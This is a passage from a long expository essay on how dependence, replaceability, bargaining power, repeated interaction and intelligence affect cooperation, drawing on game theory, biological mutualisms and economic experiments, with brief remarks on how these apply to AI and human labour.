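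Pleasant and Barclay, in *Mutual Cooperation Gives You a Stake in Your Partner's Welfare*, tested whether people help for this reason. They paired anonymous participants to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gained 4 cents if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player lost 2 cents and the defector gained 8.

After five rounds, about half of the participants could secretly help their partner. In one condition, helping made the partner more likely to stay in the game, and a participant whose partner dropped out could not play any more rounds. In the control condition, helping only increased the partner's earnings. In the survey after the first experiment, participants who had not had the chance to help answered hypothetical questions about both offers. They could pay 3 cents to raise the partner's chance of staying from 10 to 90 per cent, or pay 3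 cents to give the partner 7 cents. The first offer is worth the 3 cents if it leads to even one more round of mutual cooperation, because an extra 80 per cent chance of earning 4 cents is worth 3.2 cents on average.

The table shows how many participants gave real help, in pairs where both players had cooperated in all five rounds or both had defected in all five.

| First five rounds | Help kept the partner in the game | Help only raised the partner's earnings |
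|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, experiment 1 | 27 of 33 (82%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Both cooperated, experiment 2 | 39 of 41 (95%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |
| Both defected, experiment 1 | 11 of 28 (39%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Both defected, experiment 2 | 16 of 30 (53%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |

When help kept the partner in the game, the odds of helping in cooperative pairs were about four times as high in the first experiment and nine times as high in the second. These estimates are imprecise because the groups were small, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 1.2 to 14.6 and 1.9 to 43. Among pairs that had always defected, the differences between conditions were small enough to be due to chance.

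People who cooperate might just be more generous, so Pleasant and Barclay looked only at participants who had cooperated in the first round, before they knew how their partner would behave. In the first experiment, when help could keep the partner in the game, 83 per cent of those who ended up in cooperative pairs gave it, compared with 53 per cent of those in uncooperative pairs. When help only raised the partner's earnings, the figures were 49 and 41 per cent. This suggests that the relationship mattered as well as the person's character.

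But between half and two-thirds of participants in the fully cooperative pairs paid to increase their partner's earnings even when they had nothing to gain. The chance to keep the partner raised helping by another 27 to 29 percentage points. Barclay's statement that people "do not particularly pay" to raise a partner's earnings is therefore too strong.

After the game, Pleasant and Barclay asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "My partner and I rise together". Those who felt more interdependent had cooperated more and were more willing to help secretly. Because participants answered these questions after playing, cooperating may have made them feel more interdependent.

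The stakes are much higher in everyday life, but the causes of cooperation are harder to separate. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) defines *fitness interdependence* as how much organisms influence each other's success in passing on their genes. One example is *osotua* ("umbilical cord"), a system among Maasai herders in which partners must give each other livestock in times of need, without expecting repayment. These *need-based transfers* make it more likely that both herds will survive.

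The practice fits the stake rule, since an animal is worth most to a family that is about to lose its herd. However, Aktipis and colleagues use it as an illustration and do not measure how much of the giving comes from a stake. Herders choose their osotua partners through a process much like courtship and are then obliged to help them, so goodwill and social enforcement could also explain the gifts.

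Aktipis and colleagues also cite research on combatants that linked a sense of shared interests to feeling a stronger bond with comrades than with family. They warn that such feelings can be mistaken. Calling strangers "brothers" or putting them through extreme rituals may lead people to sacrifice themselves for others whose fate has little to do with their own.

### A partner can be alive but badly off

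A selfish agent with a stake in its partner wants the partner alive and useful, but not necessarily happy or rich. In the first example, the agent's stake is 8 whatever the partner earns, so it gains by taking the partner's income if this doesn't endanger the partner. Taking it may be worthwhile even at some risk to the partner. Suppose the agent can take 0.5 in a way that lowers the partner's chance of survival by 0.05. The added risk lowers the agent's expected payoff by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, leaving a net gain of 0.1.

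The partner may be able to resist by threatening to stop cooperating. Syme and Balliet argue in *Psychological Adaptations for Fitness Interdependence Underlie Cooperation Across Human Ecologies* (2024) that people gain leverage when they understand that others depend on them. The paper treats dependence as separate from overlapping interests. The owners of a mine and the workers in the only town near it may need each other badly and still disagree about wages.

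Syme and Balliet also distinguish mutual dependence from power. An agent has power when it affects its partner's results more than the partner affects the agent's. If the mine could run for a year without the town, but the town could last only a month without the mine, the town's threat to stop working would be weaker. Preventing a partner from leaving may make matters worse, though Aktipis and colleagues leave open whether it makes exploitation rewarding enough to destroy cooperation.

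An agent can also use its own vulnerability to exploit a partner. Kennedy and Radford (2020), in *Kin Blackmail as a Coercive Route to Altruism*, consider animals that limit their own options so that a relative must help them more. The same could happen between unrelated partners. In the first example, the partner might be able to protect itself by giving up 0.5 but refuse, expecting the agent to give up 1 instead. If both refuse, the partner may die, although each would rather have made the sacrifice.

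### In a large group, each can leave the work to others

Members of a large group may all want it to survive, but each often has too little reason to contribute. Suppose a hundred villagers live behind a dike that will certainly fail without upkeep, and each would lose 8 if it did. Each villager can give up 1 to do a share of the upkeep, which lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point. If everyone does a share, the dike is safe and each villager is 7 better off than if nobody does. But a villager who contributes gains only 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 in return for the 1 given up. Each does better by leaving the work to others, so the villagers face a social dilemma even though they all depend on the same dike. Greater foresight would not help, because even a villager who understood the situation perfectly would lose more than they gained by contributing.

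In the pair at the start of this section, the helper received a benefit of 1.6 from its own help. In the village, one contribution is worth 8 in total, but 99 per cent of that goes to other people.

If one helper is enough, the problem is milder but still grows with the size of the group. Suppose any villager can save the dike alone by giving up 1, each loses 8 if it fails, and they cannot agree in advance who will help. In the equilibrium where everyone helps with the same probability, each must find helping and waiting equally attractive, so the chance that nobody else helps must be 1 in 8. With two villagers, each helps with probability 7/8, and the chance that neither does is 1 in 64. With ten, each helps only about 21 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 1 in 10. Assigning the job to one villager would solve this, since that villager would give up 1 to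 avoid losing 8.

An animal's cells are an extreme case of shared survival, because they are genetically almost identical and nearly all die when the body does. But cancer cells can multiply at the expense of the body that keeps them alive. Aktipis argues that bodies survive long enough to reproduce only because they suppress such cheating, and that every large cooperative system needs several layers of checks to do the same. If so, a large group would need enforcement even when its members almost always survive or die together.

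### Scarcity can set survival against survival

In Wakeley and Nowak's model, hardship favours cooperation because both partners can survive it. Scarcity is different because whatever one partner uses is unavailable to the other.

Suppose two partners each have an even chance of surviving the night, and the future is again worth 9 to a survivor with a partner and 1 to a survivor alone. One finds a ration that adds 0.2 to the survival chance of whoever eats it. Since the partner is as likely to die as to live, the finder's own survival is worth 5 to the finder on average, and eating the ration gains the finder 0.2 × 5 = 1. The partner's survival is worth 8 to the finder, but only if the finder also survives. Giving the ration away therefore gains the finder 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the finder eats it.

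If the partner were weaker and the ration would raise its chance of survival by 0.3, giving the ration away would be worth 1.2 and the finder would share. Osotua partners likewise help when one herd is in trouble and the other partner can spare animals. When a drought threatens both herds, neither partner has animals to spare.

When only one agent can survive, its stake in the other's survival no longer restrains it. If a lifeboat has one seat left, the agent that takes it has a future worth 1, and the agent that gives it up has no future. Each will try to take the seat, although the day before, both would have accepted a loss to save the other.

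## Why it matters whether a partner can be replaced

An agent whose partner dies can often find another, but the survival calculations so far assumed that it has to carry on alone. In the first example of the last section, the agent's stake in its partner was 8 periods of life. Suppose it now has a 0.75 chance of finding an equally good replacement straight away. If its partner dies, it loses the 8 periods only one time in four, so its stake falls to 2. Help that raises the partner's chance of survival by 0.2 is then worth 0.4 to the agent, less than the 1 it gives up by helping, so it doesn't help.

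This agent still needs a partner as much as before, but it doesn't need this particular one. An agent may also stop needing any partner. In the last section, giving the same help stopped being worthwhile when the agent's chance of surviving alone rose from 0.5 to 0.85. The agent helps only while its chance of finding a replacement is below 0.375. If nobody can replace the partner, the agent helps only while its chance of surviving alone is below 0.8.

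A more capable agent may be better at finding or building substitutes for its partner, and at managing alone. This is the first way greater capability can end cooperation between agents whose goals are fixed.

A group can be indispensable even if each of its members is replaceable. Suppose two other agents could replace the current partner, and each has an even chance of being free, so the chance that at least one is free is 0.75, as before. The agent's stake in its current partner is 2, but its stake in all three together is 8. It would give up 1 to protect all three from a common danger, but not to protect its partner alone.

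### Nash's solution and outside options

Replaceability also affects how partners divide what they produce. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposed what is still the standard prediction. Each side's gain is what a deal gives it minus its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. This is the only rule that wastes nothing, treats sides in the same position alike, doesn't depend on the units of either payoff, and gives the same answer if we rule out deals the sides would not have chosen.

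When the sides can divide a total however they like, each gets its disagreement point plus half of what is left. The two villages at the lake could catch 200 fish a day together. Without a deal, the first village would have 35 and the newcomers 90, which leaves 75 to share. The newcomers therefore get 90 + 37.5 = 127.5, and the first village gets 35 + 37.5 = 72.5. That is more than the 50 it accepted in the earlier deal, but less than the 100 it caught before the newcomers came.

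An outside option does not increase a partner's share of a deal if it is worth less than that share. Suppose a bakery and the only mill in town can make 100 a day together. While they have no deal, the bakery makes 20 and the mill makes 10, so Nash's solution gives the bakery 55 and the mill 45. Now suppose the bakery could switch to a distant mill with worse flour and make 50. It is an easy mistake to treat that 50 as the bakery's disagreement point, which would raise its share to 70. But the bakery can't credibly threaten to leave for 50 when it already gets 55.

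In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticise economists for this mistake. Their analysis predicts that an outside option has no effect on the deal unless a bargainer would actually take it, and their experimental results fit the prediction well. An outside option therefore sets a minimum on what a bargainer receives. If the distant mill's flour were good enough for the bakery to make 80, the local mill would have to leave the bakery 80, keeping 20 for itself.

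### Competition between suppliers

Next, an identical mill opens across the street, and the bakery needs only one. If the first mill asks for 45, the second can offer the same flour for 44. They undercut each other until the price reaches 10, which is what each mill would earn without the bakery. The table compares this with the other cases.

| Situation | Mill gets | Bakery gets |
|---|---|---|
| One mill, no alternative | 45 | 55 |
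| Distant mill, worth 50 to the bakery | 45 | 55 |
| Distant mill, worth 80 to the bakery | 20 | 80 |
| Identical mill across the street | 10 | 90 |
| One mill, two competing bakeries | 80 | 20 |

The bakery needs flour just as much when there are two mills. If it made nothing without flour, a single mill could get 55, but two competing mills would still get only 10. Mohseni proves in general that when a buyer can get an input from any of several identical suppliers, each supplier gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the buyer depends on the input.

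Competition between buyers has the opposite effect, up to a limit. In the last row, each bakery raises its bid until winning would leave it with no more than the 20 it would make without flour. If both bakeries learned to make 85 a day without the mill, they would bid no more than 15 for its flour, and adding a third or fourth bakery would not raise that limit.

The two mills could bargain together. One would work for the bakery, the other would make its usual 10, and if they shared the proceeds they would get 27.5 each. But a mill that broke the agreement and sold its flour for 40 would keep all 40, and the bakery would get 60 instead of 55. The mills therefore face a social dilemma and need some way to hold each other to the agreement.

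Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues tested the effect of competition on wild vervet monkeys in South Africa (*Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, 2009). In each of two groups, they trained a low-ranking female to open a food container for everyone. Vervets trade grooming for favours, and these females began to receive more grooming relative to how much they gave. When a second female in each group learned to open another container, the first lost part of her gain.

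Competition may be only part of the explanation. *Monkeynomics* (Yong, 2009) reports that the researchers split the same total amount of apple between the two containers, so the first female was also providing less food. Because the second container opened differently and had its own trained female, neither female could fully replace the other. That may be why the first female kept some of her gain.

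### Useful but not indispensable

A partner can be worse than an agent at everything and still be worth working with. Suppose an architect earns $100 an hour from designing and can type 20 pages an hour. An assistant cannot design and types only 5 pages an hour. Those 5 pages would take the architect 15 minutes, enough time to earn $25 from designing, so an hour of the assistant's typing is worth $25 to the architect. Economists say that the assistant has a *comparative advantage* in typing, because the assistant gives up less other work to type a page than the architect does.

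The effect of greater capability on the value of a weaker partner depends on which tasks the agent improves at. If the architect becomes ten times better at designing, the value of the assistant's hour rises to 250. If the architect instead becomes ten times faster at typing, it falls to 2.50. If both happen, it stays at 25, so an agent that improves equally at everything gains as much from a weak partner as it did before.

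Even so, comparative advantage gives the assistant little security. An architect who loses the assistant earns somewhat less and carries on. If a second typist is available, the two will bid the wage down as the mills did. And if the assistant needs 30 an hour to live on, no wage will satisfy both sides.

The calculation also assumes that the architect's time is scarce. If the architect could hire an equally skilled helper for 2 an hour, 5 pages would cost 0.50, so the assistant's work on them would be worth only that much. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, thinks that most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. Smith makes an exception for the case where energy can be turned into more computing, since it could then be profitable to starve people to run more AI. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage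 shows only that people add something. To stay as well off as before, they must add more than the share of resources they need, and the AI must be unable to get the same thing from someone cheaper.

### Choosing and punishing partners in nature

Biologists call a relationship between two species a *mutualism* if both do better with it than without it. Legumes such as peas and clover have a mutualism with soil bacteria called rhizobia, which live in small swellings on the roots called nodules. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with carbon.

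This conversion takes a lot of energy, which a strain of bacteria can save by doing less of it. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* gives two reasons why such strains might spread. Plants pick up rhizobia from the soil and do not pass them on to their seedlings, so the bacteria's success is only loosely tied to the plant's. And several strains usually share one plant, so an unproductive strain can live off a plant that the others keep healthy. The villagers behind the dike had the same reason to leave the work to others.

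The plant has two possible remedies: forming nodules mainly with certain strains (*partner choice*) and supplying less to nodules that deliver little nitrogen (*sanctions*). *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* treats sanctions as less well established than partner choice. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* (2026) found a link between what pea plants supply to a nodule and how much nitrogen its bacteria can fix. Either remedy works only because the plant has other strains to rely on, since starving its only strain would harm the plant itself.

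Some partners cannot choose each other but stay together so long that one that gives nothing suffers when the other weakens. Shou's *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* describes an experiment on this with engineered yeast. One strain released lysine, a nutrient its partners needed. Some partners released adenine, which the first strain needed, while others took the lysine and gave nothing in return. On a solid surface, where neighbours stay put, the cooperative strains grew together into tall mounds and the freeloaders grew poorly. When the researchers kept mixing the cells, the freeloaders did better than the cooperators.

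Mixing gave the freeloaders a steady supply of new partners, and the cooperators couldn't avoid the freeloaders. In the legumes, by contrast, having replaceable partners can protect cooperation because the plant can favour productive strains. Replaceable partners therefore help cooperation when agents can tell which partners contribute and drop the rest, and harm it when they can't.

### When one side stops needing the other

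Fertiliser gives a legume a source of nitrogen besides its bacteria. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) studied plots in Michigan that had been fertilised for 33 years. They added a little soil from these plots, or from unfertilised plots beside them, to pots of clover seedlings, and gave the seedlings no nitrogen. After eight weeks, the clover with bacteria from the fertilised plots had grown 55 per cent less than the clover with bacteria from the unfertilised plots.

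The clover's main bacterial partner was about a third as common in the fertilised soil, and a genetic variant linked to poor partners was more than 28 times as common in the nodules. Bedwell and colleagues did not establish why. Clover that had plenty of nitrogen may have stopped sanctioning poor strains, or other bacteria may have outcompeted the good ones. In either case, the plants did badly once the fertiliser was gone. A substitute can damage a partnership that an agent may need again later.

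Partners that cannot live without each other are called *obligate*. Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, used two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, each unable to make an amino acid that the other supplied. Without stress, the strains lived together for the whole experiment, about 80 generations. The researchers also exposed 48 populations to a lethal level of salt and another 48 to a toxic chemical. Most populations crashed and then recovered, 37 with the salt and 41 with the chemical. Only one strain remained in each recovered population, and it had evolved a way to make the amino acid its partner had supplied.

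Becoming self-sufficient was enough to save these bacteria because the dependent pair was more sensitive to stress than a self-sufficient strain. An agent that plans ahead can also see that depending on a partner is a weakness when the partner may fail, so foresight gives it a reason to stop needing the partner as well as a reason to protect it. In the version of the survival example where the partner has a 0.1 chance of dying in each period, the agent could expect to live through 5.2 more periods. If it raises its chance of surviving a period alone from 0.5 to 0.85, it could expect 7.4, even though its partner is still alive. It would give up as many as 2.2 periods for this independence, and its stake in the partner would then fall from 4.2 periods to less than 1.8.

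The most extreme biological case is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts. Its ancestors had mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in most complex cells and that descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) explains that many organisms in low-oxygen places have only shrunken mitochondria, some of which supply no energy. Most of these organisms still need them to assemble clusters of iron and sulphur, without which no cell can live.

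The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes for assembling iron–sulfur clusters outside the mitochondrion, and they lost the mitochondrion itself. The genes probably came first, according to *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata*, because the organism's closest relative has both the genes and a reduced mitochondrion. The parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* also appears to assemble its clusters elsewhere in the cell, but it has kept its reduced mitochondrion, probably because the mitochondrion makes other compounds that the parasite needs.

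Working horses in the United States were replaced much faster. Mohseni reports that the country's population of horses and mules fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Suppose a horse does work worth 100 a year to a farmer and eats 60 worth of feed, so the farmer gains 40 by keeping it. Then a tractor becomes available that does the same work for 50. The horse pulls as well as before, but its work is now worth only 50 to the farmer, which doesn't cover its feed.

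Owners controlled whether their horses bred, so the number of horses could fall along with the demand for them. Horses also could not bargain or look for other work, as people can, so their case is a poor forecast for human workers. But it does show that decades of usefulness do not protect a partner once something cheaper can do its job.

### Dependence can also deepen

Long cooperation sometimes makes partners harder to replace. When a partner reliably supplies something, an organism gains little from being able to make it too, and mutations that destroy the ability do little harm. An organism that loses the ability would do worse without the partner, so it has a larger stake in the partnership.

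This has happened in fungi that live with plants. Wolfe, Tulloss and Pringle (2012), in *The Irreversible Loss of a Decomposition Pathway Marks the Single Origin*, studied *Amanita* mushrooms, some of which feed on dead plant matter while others get their carbon from living plants. The switch to living plants happened once, and the fungi that switched lost two genes for breaking down cellulose. *Susceptibility and plant immune control* describes another group of root fungi that has lost some or all of its ability to make fatty acids and gets them entirely from its host plants.

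Biologists call it a *major evolutionary transition* when separate organisms become parts of a new kind of organism. Complex cells arose this way from two very different partners, a host cell and the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. Karnkowska and Hampl report that between 1,000 and 3,000 of the bacterium's genes disappeared or moved to the host's nucleus. All known complex cells descend from an ancestor with mitochondria, and *Monocercomonoides* and its relatives are the only ones known to have lost them completely. In *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023) found no trace of mitochondria in any of three related species, which suggests a single loss about 100 million years ago.

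Mutual dependence can therefore last an extremely long time, even between very unequal partners, but the weaker one may lose all its independence. Mohseni points out that the transfer of genes to the nucleus put the host in control of its mitochondria.

It is also unclear whether dependence would deepen in the same way between agents that plan ahead. Evolution has no foresight, so a fungus can lose the genes for its only alternative to a host plant because they are of no use at the time. An agent with foresight might spend resources to keep an alternative that it never expects to use. In the bakery example, keeping the second mill open is worth up to 35 a day to the bakery, even if the bakery never buys flour from it.

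## Repeated dealings, foresight and what intelligence does in experiments with people

A bakery that buys flour from the same mill every morning could take a delivery and refuse to pay. It would gain one free delivery but lose all the later ones, so it may do better by paying even if it cares nothing for the mill. Economists call this effect the *shadow of the future*. It depends on how likely the two are to deal again, how much each values later payoffs, and how well each understands what it would lose. The last two are parts of capability, so greater intelligence seems most likely to help cooperation when dealings are repeated.

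### When the future outweighs the temptation to defect

Suppose two agents play the standard prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), and after each round there is a probability *δ* that they play again. One agent follows a strategy called *Grim*, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. If the other agent always cooperates, it can expect 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. If it defects, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

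*δ* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later round, so an agent does at least as well by cooperating if it expects at least one more round. It therefore has a reason to protect its partner's willingness to cooperate, much as it would protect a partner whose survival it had a stake in.

Foresight makes this threshold easier to reach. Suppose the two will meet again with probability 0.75, but the agent values a payoff in the next round at 60 per cent of the same payoff now. Its effective *δ* is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and it defects. If it valued that payoff at 90 per cent, its effective *δ* would be about 0.68, and it would cooperate with Grim.

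Other kinds of capability raise the threshold. If the agent learns to do better without cooperation, so that mutual defection gives it 2 points instead of 1, cooperating is worthwhile only if *δ* is at least 2/3. If it can always find a new partner who knows nothing of its past, it can get 5 points every round by defecting, so defection pays whatever the continuation probability.

### Why the threshold is not enough

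Above the threshold, two Grim players are in equilibrium, but so are two players who always defect. An agent therefore has to guess which kind of partner it has. If it cooperates with a partner that always defects, it gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round.

One way to allow for this is to ask what an agent should do if it thinks its partner is equally likely to play Grim or always defect. If Grim is the better choice, cooperation is *risk dominant*. If we multiply all the totals by 1 − *δ* to simplify them, Grim is worth (3 + *δ*)/2 on average and always defecting is worth (6 − 4*δ*)/2, so Grim is at least as good when *δ* ≥ 0.6.

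Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, describe a finer measure, which is how confident an agent must be that its partner plays Grim before cooperating is worthwhile. For the standard payoffs, the required confidence falls quickly the longer the agents expect to keep interacting.

| Continuation probability | Expected further rounds | Confidence needed |
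|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6% |

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. Participants played several repeated games, usually with a new partner for each game. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round when *δ* was above or below each threshold for the payoffs in use.

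| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the equilibrium threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Above the equilibrium threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Below the risk-dominance threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Above the risk-dominance threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Risk dominance predicts cooperation somewhat better, but neither threshold guarantees it. In two of the experiments, *δ* was 0.875 and cooperation was risk dominant. By the seventh game, 86 per cent of participants in one experiment opened with cooperation, compared with only about a third in the other. In the second experiment, the loss from cooperating with a defector was about ten times as large relative to the gains from mutual cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is worthwhile even for people who are quite unsure whether their partners will cooperate.

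The table also suggests that people learn how much future rounds matter more from experience than by working it out in advance. For one set of payoffs, the survey's estimates imply that raising *δ* from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth.

### Foresight when the last round is known

Foresight can also destroy cooperation. Suppose both agents know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. No rounds follow round 100, so both will defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same argument applies to every earlier round. This reasoning is called *backward induction*, and it leads two selfish agents to defect from the start and earn 100 points each instead of 300. Two agents who did not think about the ending until it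 was close could earn nearly 300 points each.

In experiments, cooperation tends to collapse near a known end. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length with ones that ended at random after the same number of rounds on average, and found more cooperation when the ending was random. The survey also describes a similar comparison in which people contributed to a shared fund. They gave no more on average when the ending was random, but contributions fell more steeply when the length was fixed.

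The mathematician Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that limiting the complexity of strategies can make cooperation possible even when players know which round is last. He modeled each strategy as a machine with a limited number of internal states. Grim needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. A machine that cooperates 99 times and then defects needs 100, because it has to count the rounds.

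Suppose neither player's machine can have more than 99 states. The latest round in which a machine can first defect against Grim is then round 99. It gets 5 in that round and 1 in the last, the same total of 6 it would get by cooperating in both. Defecting earlier is worse. Two Grim machines are therefore in equilibrium, and they cooperate in all 100 rounds. If one player's machine gains a hundredth state, that player can defect in the last round, and full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

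Neyman also proved that agents using machines much larger than this can come close to full cooperation if the game is long enough. People can easily count to 100, so the theorem doesn't literally describe them, but it shows how an increase in capability can remove an equilibrium that was good for both sides.

### What chess players do

If skill at reasoning backwards destroys cooperation, expert chess players should cooperate less than other people. Researchers have tested this with the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue. In one version, the first player can end the game by taking 4 dollars and leaving 1 for the other. Each pass doubles both amounts and gives the other player the same choice. After six passes the game ends, with 256 dollars for the first player and 64 for the second.

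On the sixth move, the second player does better by taking 128 than by passing and getting 64. Expecting this, the first player should take 64 on the fifth move, since they would get only 32 by passing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, so the first player should take the 4 dollars immediately.

*Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) reported that 69 per cent of the highly ranked chess players in its experiment stopped the game at the first move, including every grandmaster. Students also played closer to the theory when they faced chess players than when they faced each other. But *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2011) reported a separate experiment in which world-class chess players almost never stopped at the first move.

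Levitt and colleagues also had their players play a race to 100, a game in which players can find the winning moves by reasoning backwards and gain nothing by trusting their opponent. Many played it correctly, but those who did were not consistently more likely to stop early in the centipede game. So most of the players who passed probably did so for some reason other than an inability to reason backwards.

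Passing can be sensible for a selfish player who expects the opponent to pass too. In the version above, it makes sense for the first player to pass, planning to take 16 on the third move, if the opponent has at least a 1 in 7 chance of passing in between. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's students may have stopped earlier against chess players because they expected the chess players to stop. The two studies still conflict, since both used strong players. But the results suggest that play depends on how players expect each other to reason, as well as on how well they reason themselves.

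### Higher-scoring groups learn to cooperate

Early evidence on how general intelligence affects cooperation came from comparing universities. In 2008 the economist Garett Jones collected the results of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at different American universities, as described in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2014). Cooperation was 5 to 8 per cent higher for every extra 100 points in a university's average score on the SAT, the entrance test most of its students had taken. But students at those universities differed in many other ways, any of which could explain the pattern.

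Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, directly tested the link between intelligence and cooperation at the University of Warwick. Participants first took a Raven test, which measures reasoning by asking people to complete visual patterns. Two days later they returned to play in groups of only higher scorers or only lower scorers. The researchers did not tell participants how they had formed the groups, and almost nobody guessed. In all, 792 people took part across the versions of the experiment.

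In the main version, each player got 48 points for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. Participants played many of these repeated games, each with a new partner.

Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Among higher scorers the rate then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent, while among lower scorers it stayed at about 40 per cent. (The 2014 draft, based on fewer sessions, described the lower scorers' cooperation as declining.)

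Proto and colleagues then estimated which strategies people used in their last five games. *Conditional cooperators* use strategies such as Grim or *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last choice. The table also shows what each strategy would have earned per round against the mix of strategies in that group.

| | Higher scorers using it | Points per round | Lower scorers using it | Points per round |
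|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 87% | 46.9 | 53% | 36.4 |
| Always cooperate | 9% | 46.5 | 3% | 32.0 |
| Always defect | 4% | 32.7 | 44% | 29.0 |

The lower scorers who always defected would have earned about a quarter more by cooperating conditionally, even in their own group, where defection was common.

Much of the difference came from occasional lapses. After a round in which both had cooperated, lower scorers were more likely to defect, although this gained them only 2 points and put cooperation in the rest of the game at risk. Small differences in the lapse rate add up over several rounds. If each of two partners has a 1 per cent chance of lapsing in each round, they get through four rounds without a lapse 92 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent if each has a 5 per cent chance. A partner who has just lost 36 points to a lapse is also less likely to start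 the next game by cooperating.

### Understanding the game or caring about the partner

Several of the results count against kindness as the reason higher scorers cooperate more. The two groups cooperated equally often at first, when they knew nothing about how others would play. After the experiment, they were also about equally likely to agree that they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

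Proto and colleagues found stronger evidence when they lowered the chance of another round from 0.75 to 0.5. In three of the four higher-scoring sessions, cooperation was low and similar to that among lower scorers, while in the fourth it kept rising. By the end, an estimated 60 per cent of higher scorers always defected, compared with 4 per cent in the main version. People who cooperated out of goodwill would have less reason to stop because the game was likely to end sooner.

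Cooperation was still possible in this version, because a *δ* of 0.5 is above both the equilibrium threshold (0.08 with these payoffs) and the risk-dominance threshold (about 0.4). But for cooperation to be worthwhile, a player now had to be at least 38 per cent confident of meeting a conditional cooperator, up from 16 per cent when *δ* was 0.75. Among higher scorers, conditional cooperation and constant defection earned almost the same, so neither choice was a mistake. The claim that the groups behaved alike depends on setting aside the unusual session. In the estimates for the last five games, 40 per cent of higher scorers were conditional cooperators, compared with 23 per cent of lower scorers.

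The researchers also tried a stag hunt, in which neither player can gain by leaving a partner who is cooperating. Both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so. Intelligence therefore seems to have helped people resist a small immediate gain that would lead to a larger loss later, and it made little difference when no such gain was available.

Personality had a different effect from intelligence, which in this game affected what people learned. When Proto and colleagues grouped people by agreeableness, a trait that includes altruism and trust, the more agreeable groups began with about 10 percentage points more cooperation, but most of the difference later disappeared. More conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious.

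A single round with a stranger separates the two explanations more sharply, because there is no future to understand. Here the evidence is mixed. Burks and colleagues (2009) had trainee truck drivers play a trust game, in which one player can send money to another, who can then send some back. Those with higher scores sent more. That could be shrewd if they correctly expected a return. But as second movers, higher scorers also sent back more to people who had been generous to them, and less to people who had not. A purely selfish player would send back nothing in either case, so understanding alone cannot explain this. On the other hand, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) reported that more intelligent people defected more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. (Experimenters have since put language models that reason before answering into similar dilemmas, as a later section describes.)

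These experiments therefore support the claim that intelligence helps people find and keep to cooperation when it is in their interest, which is narrower than the claim that intelligence makes people cooperative. The Warwick study was also limited to university students with equal power, who could neither take each other's points by force nor do without a partner.

### Mixing people of different ability

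People rarely deal only with others of similar ability. In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) ran the same game with 214 people in Heidelberg, again with a continuation probability of 0.75. They put 108 of them in separate groups of higher and lower scorers and the other 106 in mixed groups.

In the first 20 games, compared with the mixed groups, cooperation was about 10 percentage points higher in the higher-scoring groups and about 22 points lower in the lower-scoring groups. After that, the higher-scoring groups no longer differed significantly from the mixed ones, but the lower-scoring groups were still about 22 points behind. Unlike in Warwick, cooperation in the lower-scoring groups also rose over time, but more slowly.

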